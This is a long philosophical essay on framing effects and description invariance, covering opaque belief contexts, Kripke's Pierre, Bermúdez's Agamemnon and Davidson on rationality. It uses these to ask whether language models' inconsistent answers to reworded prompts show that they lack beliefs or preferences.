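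Even then the conclusion may not last. Some image-recognition networks failed to judge whether two shapes were the same, and Firestone thought this showed a deep difference between them and people. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later argued in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that such visual reasoning might not need the feedback connections others had thought essential.

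Preferences raise a further difficulty because the disease problem has no correct answer that would show a model is competent. Researchers can test whether the model knows that the two descriptions are equivalent. But if its answers are inconsistent, they can't assume it has an underlying preference that a better prompt would reveal, and the same caution applies to people.

### What a sound comparison reports

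- The exact items and instructions for people and models, including any differences in practice, examples, time to think or access to earlier answers.
- The framing gap for each paraphrase as well as the average, from a design that combines every paraphrase with both frames and balances the order of the options.
- How much answers change between neutral paraphrases, and how much they change when the same prompt is repeated.
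- What each percentage counts (different people, one person's repeated answers or runs of one model) and how many of them there were.
- The model's version, temperature, reasoning setting and scoring method, with results for more than one setting.
- Results for unfamiliar scenarios alongside any famous ones, and for pairs in which the wording does change the meaning.
- The number of refusals and unusable answers in each condition.

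## Opaque belief contexts and which equivalences matter

Any comparison of people with models needs a rule about which changes of wording should not change the answer. Philosophers have argued over such rules, mainly for belief, since the 1890s. Nearly all of them accept that a sensible person can believe something about an object under one description and deny it under another. They disagree about how closely related the two descriptions must be for this to be a mistake.

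### Two names for one thing

Venus is visible before sunrise in some months and after sunset in others. Someone who calls it "the morning star" at dawn and "the evening star" at dusk may not realize that she is looking at one planet. In 1892 the German logician Gottlob Frege asked why it is informative to learn that the morning star is the evening star, but not that the morning star is the morning star, when both statements relate Venus to itself. He concluded that an expression has both a reference, which is the object, and a sense, which is a way of presenting it. A person can grasp both senses without knowing that they present the same planet.

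Swapping two names for the same thing usually doesn't change whether a sentence is true. If the morning star has no moon, neither does the evening star. But "she believes that the morning star is a planet" can be true while "she believes that the evening star is a planet" is false. The position after "believes that" is an opaque context, meaning that such a swap there can turn a true sentence into a false one. Frege explained this by proposing that words in this position stand for their usual senses, so the swap changes what the sentence is about.

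*Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956), by the American philosopher W. V. Quine, has a similar example. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat in suspicious circumstances and thinks he is a spy. Ralph also knows vaguely of a gray-haired man who is a pillar of the community, and remembers seeing him once at the beach. He doesn't think this man is a spy. Ralph doesn't know that the two are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt, so he could report Ortcutt to the police and also vote for him as mayor without reasoning badly.

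In both examples, one can reply that the two descriptions mean different things. Kripke's *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979) makes that reply much harder. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. From what he has heard of London, he concludes that it is pretty and says "Londres est jolie." Later he moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbors without translating, and says "London is not pretty." He never takes back the French sentence, because he assumes that Londres is some other city.

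Kripke relies on two everyday principles. A normal speaker who sincerely accepts a sentence on reflection believes what it expresses, and a correct translation of a true sentence is also true. Together they imply that Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that London is not pretty. Neither principle involves swapping one name for another inside a belief report, so banning such swaps won't remove the problem. Pierre means by his French sentence what other French speakers mean, and by his English one what his neighbors mean, and his evidence is about as good as theirs.

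The problem gets worse if we assume a stronger principle, that speakers who have nothing to hide accept a sentence if *and only if* they believe what it expresses. Pierre refuses to accept "London is pretty", so by this principle he doesn't believe that London is pretty, although by the first argument he does. We now contradict ourselves in describing Pierre, rather than just attributing contradictory beliefs to him.

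Yet it would be wrong to call Pierre illogical. He might be a brilliant logician and still never find the error by thinking about it. Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, quotes Kripke as saying that Pierre "lacks information, not logical acumen".

The same thing can happen with preferences. McGinn, in *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)*, argues that the puzzle isn't specifically about belief or names. Pierre might save up for a holiday in Londres while longing to get out of London. But he hasn't violated description invariance as Tversky and Kahneman define it, because they count two descriptions as the same problem only if the chooser would see them as the same on reflection. Pierre can't work out by reflection alone that Londres is London, because he needs outside information, such as a map.

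### Five kinds of equivalence

The table lists five ways in which two descriptions can be equivalent, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Equivalence | Example | Can a careful person respond differently to the two? |
|---|---|---|
| Same reference | "The man in the brown hat" and "the man at the beach" | Yes |
| Necessary equivalence: true in exactly the same possible circumstances | "7 + 5 = 12" and Fermat's last theorem | Yes, because the connection may be very hard to find |
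| Provable from what the person knows | "24 boxes at $137 each" and "$3,288 in total" | Yes, but this is harder to excuse when the proof is easy |
| Recognized by the person | The two disease wordings, once someone has pointed out that they match | Usually not, though Bermúdez defends some exceptions |
| Same meaning | "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" | Not if the person understands both and notices |

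Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Like "7 + 5 = 12", it couldn't have been false, so the two are necessarily equivalent. But nobody proved the theorem until the 1990s, and before then a mathematician could reasonably be sure of the sum and unsure of the theorem. People with limited time and ability therefore can't be expected to be equally sure of all necessarily equivalent claims.

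Some equivalences are easier to prove than others. A buyer who would pay $3,288 for 24 boxes but turns them down at $137 each could use a calculator to see that the totals are the same, and she has good reason to check. If the proof took a year, she could sensibly skip it.

The order in the table isn't perfect, because reference, necessity and meaning are relations between descriptions, whereas provability and recognition also depend on the person. For example, "London is pretty" is the standard translation of "Londres est jolie", so by ordinary standards they mean the same thing, yet Pierre responds to them differently without being irrational. It is usually fair to demand invariance when two sentences have the same meaning, but only because people who understand both usually notice that they match.

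In the disease problem, suppose that exactly 600 people are at risk and each will either be saved or die. Then "exactly 200 will be saved" and "exactly 400 will die" are true in the same circumstances, as you can show with a single subtraction. The sentences don't have the same meaning, since nobody can infer one from the other without the figure of 600. A student who reads only one version could easily prove the equivalence but has no particular reason to look for it. Frisch found that most people recognize it after seeing both versions.

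A good paraphrase, such as "accurate" for "factually correct", means almost the same as the original. Changing an answer in response to one is less excusable than in the disease problem, because there is nothing to calculate.

Relabeling the options is a more extreme case. If the storm plan that saves 200 units is called A in one prompt and B in the next, its description can stay the same word for word. The two letters are connected only by referring to this plan, but the reader can see from each prompt what the letters stand for. A preference between the plans gives no reason to choose a different plan when the letters are swapped. A model that does so must be responding partly to something other than the plans, such as a tendency to answer "A".

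### Beliefs as sets of possible worlds

On one influential view, necessarily equivalent sentences don't express two beliefs at all. Its best-known defender, the American philosopher Robert Stalnaker, identifies the content of a belief with a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way that things might have been. The content of the belief that *P* is

$$|P| = \{\,w : P \text{ is true in } w\,\}$$

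"Exactly 90 of 100 patients survive surgery" and "exactly 10 of 100 patients die" are true in the same possible worlds, so a physician who believes one believes the other.

Stalnaker starts from the role of belief in action. On his view, to believe something is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. This role depends on which possibilities a person takes seriously, and she may describe them in many ways or not at all. The view therefore suits animals, which have no sentences, as well as people.

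Both "7 + 5 = 12" and Fermat's theorem are true in every possible world. If that makes them the same belief, then any child who can add believes Fermat's theorem. Stalnaker explains such cases in two ways.

In some cases, the person doesn't know what the words mean. A child who doubts Fermat's theorem doubts whether a particular string of symbols expresses a necessary truth, not the truth itself, and there are possible worlds in which those symbols mean something false. In other cases, the person has several separate systems of belief, each consistent, which guide her on different occasions. She may hold one premise of an argument in one system and the second premise in another, and so never draw the conclusion. Reasoning consists partly of combining such systems.

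Lewis, who mentions some of Stalnaker's ideas as part of the solution he might favor, shows how Pierre's beliefs can be consistent on this view. He describes a world in which Bristol was recently beautified and renamed in honor of a Sir Ogdred Londer. The French call it "Londres" and praise it, and Pierre heard about this city. He ends up living in London, which has meanwhile decayed into slums. Everything Pierre believes is true in this world, and nothing about it would surprise him.

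But London isn't pretty there. So when we say "Pierre believes that London is pretty", the words after "that" don't specify the set of worlds that is the content of his belief. According to Lewis, the puzzle refutes a simple theory of how belief *reports* work but leaves open whether the contents of beliefs are sets of worlds.

Framing is harder for Stalnaker to explain than the case of Fermat's theorem, because a physician who recommends surgery after reading about survivors and radiation after reading about deaths knows what both sheets mean. The idea of separate systems is more promising. She could have a single belief about the death rate throughout, while the word "die" reminds her of patients she has lost and the word "survive" does not. The wording would then affect which of her other beliefs she uses, without giving her a new belief about the treatment.

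### Beliefs with a topic

Berto and Özgün (2023), in *The Logic of Framing Effects*, think instead that the two sheets give the physician different things to believe. The sentences differ in subject matter, since one is about surviving and the other about dying. Berto and Özgün rule out some familiar explanations. Unlike Pierre, the physician doesn't lack a fact. The arithmetic is trivial, both sentences are equally easy to read, and she has the concepts of survival and mortality.

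They therefore define the content of a belief as a set of worlds together with a topic. They combine this with the distinction in psychology between working memory, which holds the few things a person is thinking about now, and long-term memory, which stores everything else. Let *O* be the set of worlds that fit the information in working memory, and let *a* be the topic of that information. A person *actively* believes *P* when

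$$O \subseteq |P| \quad \text{and} \quad \text{topic}(P) \text{ is part of } a$$

So the information must guarantee that *P* is true, and the person must already be thinking about the topic of *P*. *Passive* belief has the same two conditions, but they apply to everything in long-term memory pooled together.

Suppose the physician's working memory contains the information that 90 of 100 patients survive, and that its topic is survival. The claim that 10 die is true in all the same worlds, so it passes the first test, but it fails the second because mortality isn't part of the topic. She therefore actively believes that 90 survive but not that 10 die. This can happen even if her long-term memory holds the fact that the two claims are equivalent, since she isn't thinking about it. To be consistent, she must have the equivalence in mind when she answers, as well as having learned it at some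 time.

The logic still requires some consistency. Someone who believes that John is tall and handsome also believes that he is tall, because the topic of the first belief includes his height. Active beliefs can't contradict one another, although stored ones can.

This explanation works better for the physician than for the disease problem. In both versions of that problem, students first read that experts expect the disease to kill 600 people. If this puts death among the topics in working memory, a student who reads that 200 will be saved also counts as actively believing that 400 will die, and the framing effect should disappear. Berto and Özgün could reply that the topic leaves working memory before the student chooses, but nothing in their logic implies that it will. Their logic also covers only belief, so explaining a choice requires a further account of how active beliefs affect preferences.

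Berto and Özgün's view that "not" adds no topic of its own might explain part of the 10-point gap that remained with DeKay's complete descriptions. On this view, "400 are not saved" is still about saving, and "200 do not die" is still about dying, so even people who read complete descriptions could be thinking about different topics.

In the abstract of their 2026 talk "I wasn't thinking about that!", Berto and Özgün accept that framing often comes from how a content is presented, but argue that framing caused by a difference in content is "structural and pervasive". A follower of Stalnaker can accept nearly everything they say about memory and still say that the physician has one belief, which she can use more readily to answer one question than another. Experiments on choice would probably not settle which description is right, because both allow the same answers.

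### Agamemnon's two descriptions

So far, the excuse for inconsistency has been that the person hasn't noticed the equivalence or isn't thinking about it. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues, in a 2020 book and the article *Rational framing effects* (2022), that someone can rationally value one outcome in two ways even when fully aware of the equivalence.

Bermúdez's main example is from Aeschylus. The Greek fleet is stuck at Aulis without wind, and the only remedy is for its commander, Agamemnon, to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. According to Bermúdez, Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter. Agamemnon knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter would be the same act.

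Bermúdez calls such preferences *quasi-cyclical*. Someone with cyclical preferences prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so whatever she picks, she prefers something else. Bermúdez agrees that this is irrational, but denies that Agamemnon's preferences are cyclical. He argues that "the objects of preference are framed outcomes", and Agamemnon's three framed outcomes form a circle only if we ignore the frames.

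The argument that this can be rational has four steps:

1. A rational preference rests on reasons.
2. Which reasons a person sees depends on how she frames the outcome.
3. In a complex decision, a rational person should be sensitive to all the reasons, so she must consider the outcome under more than one frame.
4. If she then has quasi-cyclical preferences, they are rational because the process that produced them was.

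Bermúdez restricts this to decisions that no single value or larger frame can settle. He also thinks such preferences are useful. A dieter may prefer cake now to good health later, and still prefer "having resisted the cake" to the cake. He cites an experiment by Mischel and Baker (1975) in which children could have a small treat at once or wait for a bigger one. Those told to think of marshmallows as white, puffy clouds, or of pretzels as little brown logs, waited 13 minutes on average. Those told to think about how the treats tasted waited 5 minutes. This is evidence that reframing helps with self-control, but it doesn't show that the children's different valuations were all rational.

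The fourth step is the weakest. A judge who listens carefully to both sides has followed a good process, but she still has to reach a verdict. Agamemnon must either sacrifice Iphigenia or not, and he prefers to sacrifice her under one description and not to under the other. He therefore has much the same trouble deciding as someone with cyclical preferences.

In one of the 27 commentaries *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published on the article, *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, Lau argues that Agamemnon's preferences hold only when other things are equal. Someone who prefers coffee to tea may still choose tea when the coffee is watery and overpriced. Likewise, Agamemnon can generally prefer failing his people to murdering his daughter and still, all things considered, prefer the sacrifice on this occasion. That final preference would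 be the same whatever he called the act. On Lau's account, the dieter left the value of having resisted out of her first valuation, although it was always part of the outcome.

Lau does accept that some framing effects are rational. Some projects may succeed only if a person approaches them with the right mindset. Lau says the person should then choose between combinations of a project and a mindset. These combinations are different options, so the person can value them differently without violating invariance.

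Other commentators describe people in Agamemnon's position as having incomplete preferences, meaning they haven't decided how to weigh one value against another. This seems more accurate than Bermúdez's description, because it allows that Agamemnon is torn for good reasons without implying that he has already ranked the options twice. Another commentary's title states a different objection, that defining preferences over framed outcomes "does not secure agents' rationality". If it did, any inconsistent chooser could escape criticism by treating each wording as a separate option.

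Bermúdez answered the commentaries in *Frames and rationality* (2022), welcoming some as new applications or refinements of his approach and replying to others as objections. His basic defense against proposals like Lau's, already present in the original article, is that nobody ever chooses between outcomes free of any description. That is probably true, but it doesn't answer Lau, because a person who can think of an act only under descriptions can still collect the reasons each description reveals and weigh them together.

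### Does the argument reach 200 saved and 400 dead?

Bermúdez himself treats the classic experiments as a different kind of case, because participants typically don't realize that the two outcomes are the same and back down when someone points it out. He adds that showing people both frames together reduces the effect, but Lambdin and Shaffer found no clear benefit from putting both versions on one page. Kühberger also doubts that the argument extends to numerical cases. He thinks it would be hard to defend different preferences for a project with a 70% chance of success and one with a 30% chance of failure.

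These cases are worth separating. "Following Artemis's will" and "murdering his daughter" refer to the same act but mention different facts about it. Someone who hears only that Agamemnon murdered his daughter can't work out that a goddess demanded it. The two descriptions are therefore not necessarily equivalent, and each can supply a reason that the other leaves out. But someone who knows that exactly 200 of the 600 were saved can work out that the other 400 died, so describing the program by its deaths adds no fact about it.

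Both programs involve possible survivors and possible deaths, whichever wording the reader sees. A defender of the argument might still say that survivors and deaths provide different reasons, such as relief at a rescue and horror at a loss. By Bermúdez's own standard, though, a rational person should take all of these reasons into account. She would then weigh the same reasons under both wordings, so they can't favor the sure program under one and the gamble under the other.

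One commentary on Bermúdez is nevertheless titled *Even simple framing effects are rational*, and both answers can still appeal to someone who knows that the descriptions match. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) reports having three intuitions about the disease problem at once: that the sure program is right in the gain version, that the gamble is right in the loss version, and that the right answer can't differ between them. Knobe compares this to a visual illusion, which persists after the viewer knows about it, and suggests that each intuition may be perfectly stable, but accepts that the three can't all be correct. A person who feels this conflict is torn, as Agamemnon is, but she can't point to any fact about the programs that she could learn from one description and not work out from the other.

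## Whether having an attitude requires invariance

Someone who feels pulled towards both answers to the disease problem still has many attitudes. She believes that 600 lives are at risk, for example, and prefers fewer deaths to more. But some researchers have taken similar contradictions in language models' answers as a reason to doubt that the models have coherent beliefs, as Smolin and Wilder (2026) note in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

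### The argument from variation

In its simplest form, the argument against models has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent has an attitude towards something only if the attitude stays the same across equivalent descriptions of that thing.
2. The model's answers differ between equivalent descriptions.
3. So the model has no attitude towards that thing.

One premise is about attitudes and the other is about answers, so the argument also has to assume that a model with the attitude would show it in its answers. This assumption isn't always true. In Huang's moral dilemmas, a bias toward the word "no" made models' answers inconsistent even where other measures indicated a fairly steady position.

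The invariance premise has defenders, at least in a weaker form. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for a model's internal state to count as belief-like. It should be accurate on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer, it should be coherent, it should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it in producing text. Coherence includes giving the same result when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. If a model seemed sure that seven is larger than two but unsure that two is smaller than or equal to seven, we wouldn't know which to treat as its view.

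But Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four requirements as matters of degree. They say people aren't perfectly coherent either, but are coherent enough that it is useful to talk about their beliefs.

They also apply the requirements to what researchers find inside a model, typically with a probe, a small separate program trained to tell from the model's internal activity whether a sentence is true. In earlier work they tested probes that other researchers had trained on sentences without negations. On common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the test included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". This marked failure of coherence may be the probe's rather than the model's, because the probe could have learned to detect some property that merely accompanied truth in its training sentences.

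Herrmann and Levinstein discuss a different argument against attributing beliefs to language models. They quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who wrote that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. They reply that this confuses what training rewards with how a model succeeds. Evolution rewarded reproduction, and people came to track the truth as a means to it. The dispute has little to do with consistency, since a sequence predictor could answer every rewording in the same way.

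### The parity reply

The obvious response to the argument from variation is that people's answers also change with the wording. If the two groups in the 1981 experiment were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen a different program under the other wording. Yet people have attitudes, so the invariance premise must be false, or at least too strong.

Smolin and Wilder make a version of this reply, pointing out that people show all the kinds of contradiction that critics have found in models. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, says that if a person produced the kind of text that models produce, we would assume that she wanted to be cooperative and believed that her words were cooperative. He then asks whether we should assume the same about a model.

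The parity reply removes an objection to the view that models have beliefs, but it gives no positive reason to accept that view. There are also grounds for rejecting the view that have nothing to do with wording. In an essay in the posthumous collection *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson argues that a computer's typed answers could show that it had mastered grammar but not that its words meant anything. To find out what it meant, an interpreter would have to see which things in a shared world caused its responses. Someone who accepts this can grant the parity reply and still deny that a text-only model thinks.

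Others are more willing to credit models with attitudes. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss the idea that models, like photocopiers, only pass on meaning from human writers. They think the hardest cases for this idea are those where a model seems to use a new name for a new thing. An interpretationist can explain such cases by saying that the model has beliefs and intentions, if this makes good sense of its behavior as a whole.

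### Is human variation smaller and more local?

An opponent of the parity reply can say that people's inconsistencies are minor exceptions in an otherwise orderly mind, while a model may have no such order behind its inconsistencies. Davidson provides a theoretical basis for this objection. He thinks we can easily understand "small perturbations against a background with which we are largely in sympathy", but that large departures from consistency make it hard to describe someone's mind at all, because beliefs get their content partly from one another. For example, we can't sensibly say that someone thinks a piece of ice is melting unless she has many true beliefs about ice, water and cold.

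The objection makes three independent claims about people. One of them, that human variation is smaller than models', is doubtful. Most of the six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested had larger framing gaps than people usually do, but one was in the human range, and an open reasoning model had almost no gap until the prompt named the experiment.

The claim that human variation follows a pattern holds up better. People mostly respond to changes of meaning or emphasis, whereas some models also respond to labels and layout. It is easy to see why the word "die" might affect someone's choice, but a missing colon is no reason to change an answer. Even so, human thoughts often have causes that aren't reasons. Davidson's example is humming a tune to bring back a forgotten name. An agent with a mind can occasionally be affected by such causes, but if they explained most of what it did, it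 might not have a mind.

Smolin and Wilder have the most direct evidence on the remaining claim, the one about a stable background. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. Each model answered 16 questions about every case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision.

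Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number could account for all 16 answers. Call it *z*, the model's degree of belief that, say, the patient has the disease. For a yes-no question *j*, their formula is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where *α* is how ready the model is to answer "yes" to that question and *β*, which must be positive, is how sharply its answers depend on *z*. They estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%. Weaker models were much less predictable.

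Because each question has its own *α*, this result alone doesn't rule out framing effects. A model that was always more cautious about one kind of question would still fit the formula. So Smolin and Wilder also presented the same decision in three ways. Suppose a model puts the chance that a patient has the disease at 40%.

| How the question describes the decision | What the figures imply at 40% |
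|---|---|
| Act if the probability is above one-third | 40% is above 33%, so act |
| A bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 otherwise | 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, so take the bet |
| Missing a case costs twice as much as a false alarm | Not acting costs 0.8 on average and acting costs 0.6, so act |

Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the question described a bet. If such a model needed 50% to take the bet, it would refuse it but act under the first and last descriptions. Its answers would conflict even though its belief about the patient stayed at 40%. The argument from variation fails in a case like this, because the wording changes how the model uses its belief but not the belief itself. These framing effects were largely absent in the strongest models.

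The study suggests that the strongest models have the kind of stable background the objection requires, though the objection remains a serious one for the smallest models. But the study tested only models' beliefs about facts. It did not test people, preferences between outcomes, or gain-loss wording.

### Can people be brought to see the conflict?

Another difference may be in how an agent reacts to seeing its two answers together. According to Davidson, a person can believe a claim and also believe its negation as long as she keeps the two apart, but she can't believe an outright contradiction while seeing that it is one. If someone seemed to, he thinks we would have misinterpreted her. So if an agent saw its two answers together, understood them and was not troubled at all, that would be a reason to doubt that either expressed an attitude.

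People pass part of this test, since most of Frisch's students agreed that the two versions of the disease problem deserved the same answer. But there is little evidence that people then correct themselves. The ability to see the conflict also can't be a general condition for having attitudes if animals have any, since nobody can show a fish, for example, that its choices are inconsistent. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, attributes beliefs even to birds and fish.

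The objector could reasonably apply the test only to agents that use language. This would not yet separate people from models, because experimenters have hardly tested models in this way.

Davidson distinguishes holding inconsistent attitudes at one time from changing one's attitudes over time, which he finds much less puzzling. A model's conflicting answers in separate conversations look more like a change over time, or even a disagreement between two people, than like one mind contradicting itself. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must be stable over time.

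It may therefore matter whether the attitude belongs to the model in general or only to the model in one conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, without asking for a number. They then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's answers about a case came from which piece of reasoning it had just written. Answers given after one piece also often helped to predict answers given after another, so the models' views overlapped between pieces.

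If a model's attitudes belong to single conversations, comparing conversations can't show that it lacks an attitude in any of them, though such attitudes would be very short-lived. If they belong to the model as a whole, the comparison is fair, but it should cover many conversations. A model that picks the sure plan in 60% of them might have a weak preference for it.

### Perhaps people have no preference here either

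The parity reply relies on the claim that people have attitudes. This is obviously true in general, but the invariance premise is about particular attitudes. A student could have many beliefs and preferences but none about Programs A and B, and her inconsistency would then be what we should expect if the premise is true.

Research on constructed preference makes this a serious possibility. If different ways of asking about preferences produce different orderings, Slovic writes, "in what sense do they exist?" In a study he describes, 67% of people choosing directly between two highway safety programs took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others received the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programs equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied that they would choose the program that saved more lives.

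That study compared different groups, but individuals do the same. In an experiment by Irwin and colleagues (1993), people compared better air quality with a better computer, and 41% chose the air but put a higher price on the computer. Slovic concludes that people don't read such preferences off a "master list". He limits this conclusion to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as those between jobs or surgical treatments, so it gives no reason to doubt that someone prefers tea to coffee.

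The disease problem fits his description well, since few people have ever had to weigh 200 certain survivors against a one-third chance of 600. So the objection probably succeeds for many people. If it does, the disease problem can't support the parity reply by proving that an agent can have a preference that changes with its description, because the students may not have had the preference.

But the objection doesn't help the case against models much. If a person can lack this preference and still have many others, a model's inconsistency doesn't rule out the same for the model.

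A preference that someone has just constructed may also be real. Dennett imagines a customer who orders baked beans and has no number in mind when the waiter asks how many. He argues that speaking often forces people to state more exact desires than they had, and that they then acquire an interest in getting exactly what they said. Slovic likewise recommends helping people build a defensible preference instead of looking for an existing one. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, infers that the process of asking matters, and mentions jury deliberations.

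Practice can make constructed preferences more orderly. Slovic notes that traders overcame preference reversals in markets that gave them repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. They may have discovered preferences they already had or formed stable ones through trading.

### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

An agent that gives conflicting answers may have no attitude on the question. A student who picks whichever program is described more appealingly, and has no other leaning, has no preference between the programs, though she may have preferences about other things. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled the answer options in a census survey, language models answered almost at random. The models probably had no opinions on those questions, but they could still have had beliefs about other things, such as the capital of France.

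The agent may instead have an attitude that is graded or indeterminate. Someone who is 60% confident of rain has a graded attitude, which is still definite. An attitude is indeterminate when nothing settles what it is. Dennett thinks this happens when people seem to hold contradictory beliefs, and he compares describing their beliefs to drawing the wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier.

GPT-4.1 could be an example of this. It always took the sure plan under the gain wording and usually gambled under the loss wording. We could say that it prefers the sure plan but is averse to guaranteed losses, or that it slightly prefers the gamble but is strongly drawn to guaranteed rescues. Both descriptions fit those choices, and if they also fit everything else the model did, Dennett would say that neither is the correct one.

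No amount of inconsistency on one question can establish the most sweeping conclusion, that the agent has no attitudes at all. On Davidson's view, beliefs depend on one another, so widespread inconsistency could support that conclusion by making it unclear what any of the agent's beliefs were about. But the inconsistency would have to extend to ordinary matters, such as whether ice is cold. The disease problem alone therefore provides very little of the evidence needed to conclude that models have no beliefs.

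### A condition for having attitudes or a standard for good ones

On his way home from work at Princeton, Davidson once walked into the house next door by mistake. His neighbor's wife was there and offered him a drink. He thought someone had rearranged the furniture, and then that much of it was new. He put all this down to his neighbor's kindness and his wife's habits until he realized that the room was a mirror image of his own and that he was in the wrong house.

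By his own account, he fell short of his standards of reasoning. But nobody could explain what he did wrong without saying that he believed he was at home. Just as only someone who has made a promise can break it, a standard of rationality applies only to someone who already has attitudes.

Tversky and Kahneman present description invariance as a standard of this kind. A critic therefore can't use the same gap to show both that a model's preferences are irrational and that it has none. If GPT-4.1 has no preferences, its 62-point gap isn't irrational, though it may still be a good reason not to ask the model for advice.

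For Davidson, the two roles of rationality are connected. He imagines someone choosing between a large, a medium and a small house, which rent for $1,000, $800 and $600 a month. The renter prefers the large house to the medium one and the medium one to the small one, because each time he gets more space for a little more money. But he prefers the small house to the large one, because the difference in rent between those two is too great. When a critic calls this irrational, the renter replies that he doesn't share the critic's standards.

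Davidson thinks the critic's mistake was asking the renter to accept the standards. Anyone who has preferences already conforms to such standards most of the time, since otherwise we couldn't tell what he preferred. When he breaks one, he departs from his own usual way of thinking. He must conform on the whole to have attitudes at all, but he can still fail to meet the standard on a given occasion.

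This seems the right way to treat invariance. It explains how the students could violate it in the disease problem and still have minds, and why an agent that violated it everywhere would be unintelligible. It doesn't provide a cutoff, and Davidson denies that there is a definite list of basic principles or a way to settle in advance how much deviation we can make sense of.

### Four weaker requirements

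If full invariance is too much to ask, one of these might replace it:

- *Invariance under recognized equivalence.* The agent gives the same answer once it sees that two descriptions are equivalent.
- *Variation that content explains.* When the answer changes, it changes because of something the words mean or emphasize.
- *Repair.* When someone points out a conflict, the agent resolves it or gives a reason for keeping both answers.
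- *Invariance in most cases.* The agent's answers usually survive rewording, though not always.

Invariance under recognized equivalence requires an agent's attitudes to stay the same only across descriptions the agent recognizes as equivalent. Kripke's Pierre doesn't violate this requirement, because he has no way of knowing that Londres is London. But it seems too weak, since even a thermostat satisfies it by never recognizing any equivalence. It may also be too strict for people like Agamemnon, if Bermúdez is right that they can rationally value an act differently under two descriptions they know to be of the same act.

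The requirement that content explain the variation rules out answers that depend on a colon in the prompt, but it is harder to apply when the context changes as well as the wording. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point to the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance. To accept a claim is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, as a defense lawyer might accept in court that her client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance can vary with what is at stake, but belief is not supposed to. A model whose answers changed sensibly from one setting to another might therefore accept claims but have no beliefs. Other philosophers think that belief itself comes in fragments, so that different contexts bring out different beliefs. On their view, the same changes would not count against belief.

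Only agents that can discuss their answers can meet the repair requirement, but it distinguishes an agent that hasn't noticed a conflict from one that doesn't care. Requiring invariance in most cases fits Davidson's position best, but whether an agent meets that requirement depends on how one counts cases. An experimenter could raise any agent's score by adding trivial rewordings to the test.

The table applies each requirement to a person facing the disease problem and to the two kinds of model.

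| Requirement | Person in the disease problem | Conversational model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance under recognized equivalence | Partly met: most people say the versions deserve the same answer, but this doesn't show that they would give it | Evidence lacking | Evidence lacking |
| Variation that content explains | Mostly met: the wording stresses either survival or death | Partly met: emphasis matters, but so do labels and layout | Partly met: gain-loss wording changes advice, and some biases towards words and positions remain |
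| Repair | Evidence lacking: people seldom defend the conflict, but may not correct it | Evidence lacking | Evidence lacking |
| Invariance in most cases | Probably met: even here, 72% of one group chose the same program twice, though memory may have helped | Varies: small open models kept their usual answer in about nine paraphrases out of ten, but did worse with new labels | Probably met for factual judgments by the strongest models, but wording changed about a third of recommendations |

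The table has gaps where the comparison would be most useful. The advice experiment in which telling models to ignore the phrasing removed only about a third of the changed recommendations comes closest to testing recognized equivalence. But the researchers didn't check whether the models had recognized that the two requests were equivalent, so the remaining changes may reflect a failure to recognize this. The entry for factual judgments also needs some care, because Smolin and Wilder ranked models by general capability and did not isolate the effect of reasoning.

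None of these requirements is enough by itself to show that an agent has attitudes. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model could keep track of which sentences most Westerners believe. That record would be about as coherent as a set of beliefs, and it would survive rewording, but it wouldn't be what the model itself believed.

### How the three views of attitudes rank them

A dispositionalist will give the most weight to invariance across most rewordings, since a few failures matter little among a great many dispositions. The tendency to repair inconsistencies is one more disposition, and a valuable one in an agent that can talk. Whether content explains the remaining variation matters less, as long as there is little of it.

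Interpretationists also want invariance in most cases, but they have a special reason to care about content. Dennett contrasts predicting what something will do from its beliefs and desires with predicting it from its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring because someone built it to. If a model's answer changes when "saved" becomes "die", we can predict the change by supposing the model cares about deaths, but if the answer changes when a colon disappears, we need to know how the model works to predict it. The more often we need such knowledge, the less we gain by talking about the model's beliefs. Recognized equivalence and repair matter to an interpretationist mainly as further behavior to interpret.

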